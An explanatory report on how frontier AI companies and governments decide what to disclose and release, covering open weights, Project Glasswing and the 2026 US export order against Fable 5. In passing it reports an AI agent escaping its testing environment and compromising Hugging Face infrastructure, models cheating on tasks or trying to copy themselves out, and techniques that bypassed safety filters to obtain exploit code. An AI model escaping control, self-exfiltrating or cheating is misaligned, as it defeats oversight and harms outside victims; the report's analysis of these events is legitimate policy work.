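# National regulation and corporate openness in frontier AI development

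## What can be disclosed, to whom, and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They decide whether to tell outsiders that a model exists, how they made it, what it can do and what has gone wrong with it, and whether to let anyone else have a copy. Governments increasingly want a part in these decisions. They may ask to examine a model before its release, require its developer to publish information, or impose export controls, which require a company to get permission before transferring a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

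*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the risks and benefits of a release depend on which parts of the system the developer publishes. It therefore rejects as a false dichotomy the single choice between "open" and "closed" AI that public debate tends to assume. The parts differ considerably in what they reveal and in whether the developer can later withdraw them.

### Weights, training compute and API access

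A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After a vast number of adjustments, the weights hold everything the model has learned. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion for Muse Spark Open.

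Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Many laws use it as a threshold, partly because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the finished model. It also predicts performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the relation as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text. OpenAI found the constants a, b and c by fitting the curve to smaller models. Since b is negative, loss falls towards a minimum of c as compute grows. OpenAI accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A rival who knew the value of C for GPT-4 would therefore know roughly how much compute they needed to match it. The report's chart of the fit sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see how accurate the prediction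 was without learning how much compute GPT-4 used.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can raise a finished model's effective capabilities well beyond what its training compute suggests by spending more computation on each task.

Most people who use a frontier model never have a copy of it. With access through an application programming interface (API), a customer's software sends requests over the internet to the provider's computers, where the weights stay, and gets answers back. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's own service, if at all. The provider can log and limit requests, correct a fault for every user at once, and cancel accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer has no such control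 over the copies. A user can retrain a copy on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests, without the developer knowing.

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that websites hosting models can take down their copies, which makes the weights harder for casual users to get, but anyone who has saved the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make those people install a later fix.

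The contrast with API access is slightly weaker than it seems. Cancelling an account stops future use, but the customer keeps the answers already received and can train another model on them to copy some of the original's abilities (known as distillation). Outsiders can also sometimes work out what a provider has withheld. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) mentions that researchers determined the sizes of the GPT-3 models by testing them through OpenAI's API.

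Being allowed to download a model also doesn't mean being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning what a developer makes available and to whom, from access, which depends on things like computing resources and technical skill. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on a desktop, but that setup requires two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. People without such machines can use the open-weight model through an API from one of several hosting companies, on computers that Meta does not run.

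### Kinds of disclosure and their audiences

Solaiman divides what a developer can release into the model itself, material that helps outsiders judge its risks, and material that helps them build another one. Developers often release one of these without the others. Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data and code, so users can run the models but not reproduce them. The BigScience research community, which built the language model BLOOM openly, is one of the exceptions. A company can also publish detailed information about a model that the public cannot use. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed detailed test results and a large jump in cyber capabilities for its Mythos model before any release.

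If a model finds a flaw in software that millions of people rely on, publishing it immediately helps attackers as well as the people who have to repair it. A developer may therefore prefer to go to the repairers first, as Anthropic did with selected partners in its Project Glasswing.

Often only the developer knows that an incident has occurred. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the US policy institute American Action Forum, describes how an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That incident had an outside victim, but a model that cheats on its tasks, or tries and fails to copy itself out of the laboratory, may leave no trace that an outsider could find. SB 53, a 2025 California law, therefore requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the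 state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The most basic fact a developer can disclose is that a model exists. An undisclosed model is one its developer has trained and may be using but has not announced. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, where they can write code, generate training data and help to develop their own successors. Yet *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on such models at least every 90 days. The questions they would prioritise include how far a model's abilities exceed those of public models, and what share of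 the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Companies can disclose each of these things to a wide or narrow audience. They may give an auditor access that the public doesn't have. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. A company can also share information privately with its own government, a foreign one, or both. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers (filters that screen for harmful use) to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Government testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. Publishing the same findings would have shown attackers how to get around the filters.

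Charnock and colleagues generalise from cases like these and want a summary published for everyone, with the sensitive detail reserved for auditors and regulators. This addresses most worries about revealing secrets, but the public then has to trust the people who saw the detail. Charnock and colleagues concede that even a regulator cannot easily verify a report without access to the models.

### What companies and governments stand to gain

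A company that sells API access has a commercial reason to withhold its weights, because a customer who has them can run the model with another host. American Action Forum cites a study in which closed models cost on average six times as much as open ones. Releasing weights for free can also serve a commercial purpose, by attracting developers who adapt the model and build products on it. The owner can still reserve some rights, as Meta does with Muse Spark Open, whose licence lets many developers use the model for free under limited commercial terms.

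Protecting trade secrets is mostly a reason not to disclose information. Competitors could learn about a new training run long before the release from even a dull-sounding figure, such as the share of a company's computers that serves its internal models. Charnock and colleagues add that a sudden rise in that figure might push rivals to speed up their own research, which would harm everybody.

Concern for reputation can encourage disclosure or discourage it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, which presumably also makes it easier for a laboratory to recruit. But a company that expects to have to publish its failures may look for them less carefully, a concern that Charnock and colleagues take from METR. Candour with regulators earns some trust, but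 it also creates a written record that officials can later use against the company.

Safety is the hardest motive to assess from outside because it often leads to the same decisions as commercial interest. A company that withholds its training method to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading behaves exactly like one that withholds it to stay ahead of competitors.

Governments also have mixed motives. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta with worries about fraud and malware, but also warned that competition and innovation would suffer if only a few firms held the technology. Concerns about economic lead and security now both shape the debate over Chinese models. American Action Forum reports that US businesses are adopting these models because they are cheap and adaptable, while the Trump administration is considering measures to discourage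 or restrict their use because of concerns about data privacy and dependence. Governments also value control for its own sake, and publishing a model's weights means there is no longer a single company they can instruct.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, dataset and training code, because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions with time to study the effects of each. It released a version with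 345 million parameters to the public and shared the two largest with partners in AI and security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's handling of the matter, particularly its hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model after nine months. By then, partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the text GPT-2 produced. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the medium version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. This is reasoning from marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increments can accumulate, as they did in the Cornell ratings, where the full model scored 0.19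 points above the next largest but 0.84 above the medium version.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. This evidence does not settle whether delaying the release was worthwhile. The record would have looked much the same whether the model was harmless or was dangerous but handled carefully, and other developers had released larger models in the meantime.

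Solaiman found that large companies moved towards closed release after GPT-2, especially for their more powerful language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 went further in this direction. It gave detailed exam results (GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam) and came with an account of the model's risks, but it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" in a single sentence, without indicating which mattered more. It said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against transparency.

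Meta had taken a different course a few weeks earlier. On 24 February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. A week later, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. Users put copies on other sites, and Meta filed takedown requests. The episode is good evidence that vetting people gives little protection once they can download the weights. The senators who wrote to Meta that June asked whether it had considered API access instead. Meta continued to publish the weights of later Llama models, though under restrictive licences and without the training code.

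Many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, but that dependence did not last. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 model on several benchmarks. The release shocked investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, whereas the license for its V3 model, released a month earlier, had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the competitive pressure that followed. Baidu, whose chief executive had prominently defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

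Companies have kept changing course since. Meta broke with its earlier practice in April 2026 by launching Muse Spark as a closed model, a change that Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot. Mark Zuckerberg then called for lower US barriers to open models. Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the open-weight field at the time, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Six months after the Muse Spark launch, Meta published the weights of a version of the model.

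### Who should decide

OpenAI in 2019 and Meta in 2023 decided for themselves how to release their models. The senators could only ask questions, and only after LLaMA was already in circulation. There are now five competing views on whether companies should keep making these decisions themselves.

Some people would let the developer decide what to disclose, because it knows the model best and has the most to lose commercially from a bad choice. Others would let the developer's home government see a model first and delay its release if necessary. Executive Order 14409 has moved the United States in this direction. Advocates of a public disclosure duty want the law to make companies publish information about their models, risks and safeguards, whether or not they release the models. Supporters of open weights think developers should release the models themselves, and the Chinese government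 has a version of this position that combines open release with export control. In countries that rely on foreign models, some argue for guaranteed access that neither a foreign company nor its government could cut off at will.

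## The case for letting companies choose what they reveal

The people who build a frontier model have usually been using it for weeks before anyone else hears of it. They know which of its abilities surprised them, which safeguards are half finished and which test results they don't trust. Lawmakers who write disclosure rules have to guess, perhaps years ahead, which facts about a future model will matter. If they guess wrong, a company could comply by publishing harmless figures without mentioning a new danger, or could be forced to publish a detail that attackers can use immediately.

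A single rule on publication would also cost some companies far more than others. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that the big developers have all paid for their training runs already, so the relevant cost is what each gives up by publishing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, and would have less reason to pay for the next round of research if they had to give away the weights or the method. Meta gives up far less because it earns its money mainly from advertising.

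Companies can also act faster than legislatures, and the events of April 2026 gave supporters of this view their best example.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly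 to people who would use them less carefully, and wanted defenders to have them first.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The public got benchmark scores and details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company knew of the flaw in April. This is a neat way to commit to a disclosure before making it, and a statute drafted before 2026 is very unlikely to have required it.

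In a progress report on 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The best check on the model's judgement is Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but that only 1,094 were high or critical.

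Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches by 22 May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws by the same date, evidently including less serious ones. Both figures are early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

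These numbers support Anthropic's decision better than its headline total does. If the company had put the model on general sale in April, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws when almost none of these had patches. The numbers also show that a head start achieves little by itself, because giving the model to more people finds more flaws but doesn't fix them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project.

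Independent observers disagreed about the decision. The software developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised the concern that the decision concentrated power, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held exploits for almost every well-known software project. The decision also gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal the model's weights.

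Anthropic now sells one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos goes to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

### Different choices at OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba

OpenAI faced the same problem and was more willing to grant access. In February 2026 it had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies the identity of security workers and then relaxes some refusals for them. OpenAI said at the launch that approved users still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era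 of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria instead of case-by-case decisions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list.

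Access widened again in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets security vendors build GPT-5.5, with the relaxed refusals, into the products they sell.

OpenAI also believed that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current general models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models. Five weeks later Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Part of this difference may come from the models, since each company was mainly judging its own. Even so, the disagreement weakens the argument that companies should decide what to reveal because they know more, since the public had two expert opinions and no good way to choose between them. In practice the companies have moved closer together. In October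 Anthropic opened a programme that security teams can apply to join, with three tiers of access.

Meta publishes the weights of some models but keeps those of its best models private. On 12 October it launched its most capable series so far, described in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), through its API and its own coding product. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an older and weaker model. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

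Meta changed course before reaching this position. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August, then promised five days later to publish weights for a version of it. Patience argues that such a quick change looks more like a response to something than a strategy, and that a business planning several years ahead cannot easily rely on such a supplier. Alibaba's customers saw similar changes when the company kept its top Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8.

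Some of this instability has led to more openness. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Meta's Muse Spark Open and a model from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Meta responded to that competition without any law requiring it to. But it is also free to stop publishing weights whenever its interests change, as it did in April.

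### What companies volunteer and what they hold back

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That total is valuable because it lets readers work out that the model made publishable progress on roughly one problem in eleven, which they could not have learned from the successes alone.

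About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Mathematicians can therefore be certain of many of the results without trusting OpenAI. But they could not use the model, and its skill at proving theorems doesn't show whether it would help someone attack a power grid.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI voluntarily published something closer to a trade secret, the record of its pretraining loss, which measures its base models' error in predicting text. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This showed outsiders that progress was speeding up when standard scaling laws would have suggested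 a slowdown. Few legal duties would have produced such a figure. Still, OpenAI chose the measure and the date, and it used its own code as the test text, so outsiders presumably cannot repeat the measurement.

Anthropic did something similar in August. According to Platformer, it published a blog post about an unreleased model's progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematical results make good news because they advertise what a model can do and seldom frighten anyone.

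A company can say nothing about most of what it runs internally. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the undisclosed models at top AI companies were about two months ahead of public ones. The paper gives no method, so the figure is probably an informed guess. Its explanation of the gap is more solid. After training a model, a company needs weeks to teach it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks, and staff can use it in the meantime. The paper's example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. The public knew about o3 during those months, so the case shows a delay in release, not in disclosure.

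The institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because programmes for selected defenders add a stage between internal use and public release. Some developers' models are entirely hidden from the public. For example, Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released one. Even a two-month lead can matter, because Mythos Preview's first partners found ten thousand serious flaws in about one month.

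### Why silence should count as bad news

There is an economic argument that companies would reveal nearly everything without any law. It comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In both, a seller knows the quality of a product and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie.

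Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stays silent, buyers expect 50. A firm with a quality of 80 then loses 30 by staying silent, so it discloses, as does every other firm above 50. Only the lower half is now silent, so buyers expect 25 from a silent firm, and firms between 25 and 50 disclose too. This repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers assume that any silent firm has the lowest quality.

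This changes if disclosure is expensive. Let it cost 20. When all firms are silent and buyers pay 50, only firms above 70 gain by disclosing, since a firm at 70 would receive 70 − 20 = 50 either way. The firms left over have an average quality of 35, so those above 55 now disclose, then those above 47.5, and so on. The process stops at the quality q where a firm does equally well by speaking or staying silent:

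q − 20 = q/2, so q = 40.

Firms below 40 stay silent, and buyers pay each of them 20, the average of the group, because they can't tell a firm at 39 from a firm at 2. In general the cut-off is twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 50 or more no firm gains by disclosing.

When an AI developer discloses information, much of the harm to it comes from what competitors learn. This makes it hard to argue both that companies should be allowed to keep their trade secrets and that the market will lead them to disclose the rest. The more valuable the secrets are, the stronger the first argument is and the weaker the second.

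Disclosure can fail even if it is free, because buyers may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose half the firms have never tested their product, and buyers can't tell which half. An untested product is worth 50 on average, so buyers can't treat silence as proof of bad quality. Firms that have tested and scored below about 41 can therefore hide among the untested ones. Firms may also prefer not to test at all. An undisclosed model is an extreme case, because outsiders who don't know it exists can't infer anything from the firm's silence about it.

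The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good. A customer who wants to secure a network would welcome a model that excels at finding software flaws, but the same ability would worry an official who has to protect a country's hospitals. If a developer doesn't mention the ability, that could mean that the model lacks it or that it has too much of it. The buyers in the example also pay only for quality they experience themselves. A company that uses a model to write code has little reason to pay extra for safeguards against an attack on somebody else, so a developer that keeps quiet about those safeguards won't get a lower price.

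### The conflict of interest

Companies gain or lose money depending on what they disclose, and critics can cite plenty of evidence from 2026 that this affects their decisions. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* names a shortage of computing power as a further reason for restricting Mythos Preview. If that is right, Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway, and safety was the more attractive explanation to give. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which also combined warnings with restricted access. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. The danger is still real, as Mozilla's 271 repairs show.

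The timing of the public release is more troubling. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that the safeguards it needed for general access did not yet exist. The public was already using Fable 5 by 12 June, when a US government order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its strongest models. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in those ten days, or been close to finishing them when it wrote. But Anthropic had set the standard, decided when it had met it, and stood to earn money from the release.

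Meta's practice raises the same difficulty, but with the release of model weights, which can't be undone. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model met the release thresholds in a safety framework that Meta itself wrote. It published detailed results with the weights and promised to publish the full evaluation report later.

The companies reply partly by citing roles for outsiders. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AISI so they could test its abilities and safeguards. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing. Both companies thereby concede that their own word is not enough, but each still decides what to hand over and whether to act on the findings.

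OpenAI also replies that objective criteria leave less room for favouritism. If a verified security worker at a small hospital can qualify on the same terms as one at a large bank, the company's commercial preferences matter less. This is a good answer to complaints about who gets access, but it doesn't address what the company reveals about the model, for which OpenAI has proposed no comparable test.

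Meta has gone furthest in changing who makes the decision. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business publication, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and that other companies should adopt the same arrangement. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* says it is hard to be confident that Meta will deliver on its promises. Patience considers the change a real concession in a company that its founder controls, but says the test will come when the board has to judge the release of a truly frontier model. Meta has since withheld the weights of Muse Wonder, so nobody yet knows whether the board would stop Zuckerberg from publishing a model he wanted to publish.

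## The case for government seeing models first and delaying release

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 because it judged the model too good at breaking into computers. No law required this, and a less careful company with the same model could have sold it to anyone. People who want the government to see such models before the public does don't think a country's safety should depend on which company builds them.

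A model that can shut down a payment network endangers people who never chose to use the model, and protecting those people is normally the state's job. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, likens advanced AI to sensors, lasers and avionics. These technologies have civilian and military uses, and governments already control their export under an international agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

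The state also has knowledge that developers lack. A company can test its model on public software and mock networks, but it usually can't test it on classified networks, and it doesn't know which flaws foreign intelligence services are already exploiting. Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told him Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment in hours. Ojha, citing The Economist for this account in *The AI Kill Switch*, warns that nobody has explained what access the model started with or whether the network was live. Ojha thinks a controlled test is the most likely explanation. Even a controlled test would have taught officials something Anthropic could not have learned alone.

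Defenders also need time because, as Project Glasswing showed, models can find software flaws much faster than people can fix them. A government with a month's notice of a dangerous model can order its own agencies to fix their systems, and can warn hospitals and utilities that aren't among any AI company's partners.

The claim about official knowledge is weaker in practice than in principle for the United States in 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The NSA has largely escaped the cuts, though the administration purged its leadership in 2025.

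The leading companies accept much of the argument and disagree with the administration mainly about procedure. Days before Anthropic clashed with the government, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the state should have the power to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no laboratory should make such decisions alone.

### From voluntary testing to Executive Order 14409

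On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine new models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under the Biden administration. CAISI could test the models but could not block their release.

Some officials wanted to go further, including Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. He suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", which would require a company to prove its model safe before selling it. The White House instead drafted an order for a voluntary review of up to 90 days. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew the order hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it would slow American firms competing with China. David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March, dropped his opposition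 once the review period was cut to 30 days.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 contains the provisions on frontier models.

The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy helps keep the test questions out of training data and helps prevent other governments from learning which attacks worry the NSA most. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold. If they classify the threshold too, a company's researchers may not know whether the model they are training will cross it.

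The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that this differs from the 30 days before public release that press accounts often described. Suppose a company finishes a covered model on 1 September. The government could examine it until 1 October, when a power company or a software firm might get it as a trusted partner. The order sets no date for releasing it to anyone else. The developer and the government choose the partners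 together, but the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

To speed up repairs, Section 2 creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should go out first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for this. The Service also says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

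Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can refuse to take part. The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves all existing agency powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

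On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

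At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

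The letter didn't specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

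Anthropic then tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and all of them could produce the same code. If that is right, the marginal risk from this technique was close to zero. The government may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that CAISI does such assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't know how without seeing the assessment.

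On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

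Supporters of early government access have to explain why it didn't help with Fable, which the government took part in testing before the launch but still stopped three days after it. Early access achieves little if nobody has settled who decides, by what date and on what evidence. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a standard evaluation process and of proportionate remedies. Sacks's account supports him. If Anthropic did refuse to fix the flaw, officials had no milder way to compel a fix, such as a deadline with fines, and they imposed a total ban.

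### How an "is informed" letter works

US export rules normally list the goods and technologies that need a licence, and the Commerce Department usually changes the rules through a public procedure with time for comment. BIS can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a certain kind of transaction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that they don't have to approve these letters.

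BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere. The order was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

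Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers found its legal basis odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter applied to all foreigners and didn't explain what military intelligence use the models would serve. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

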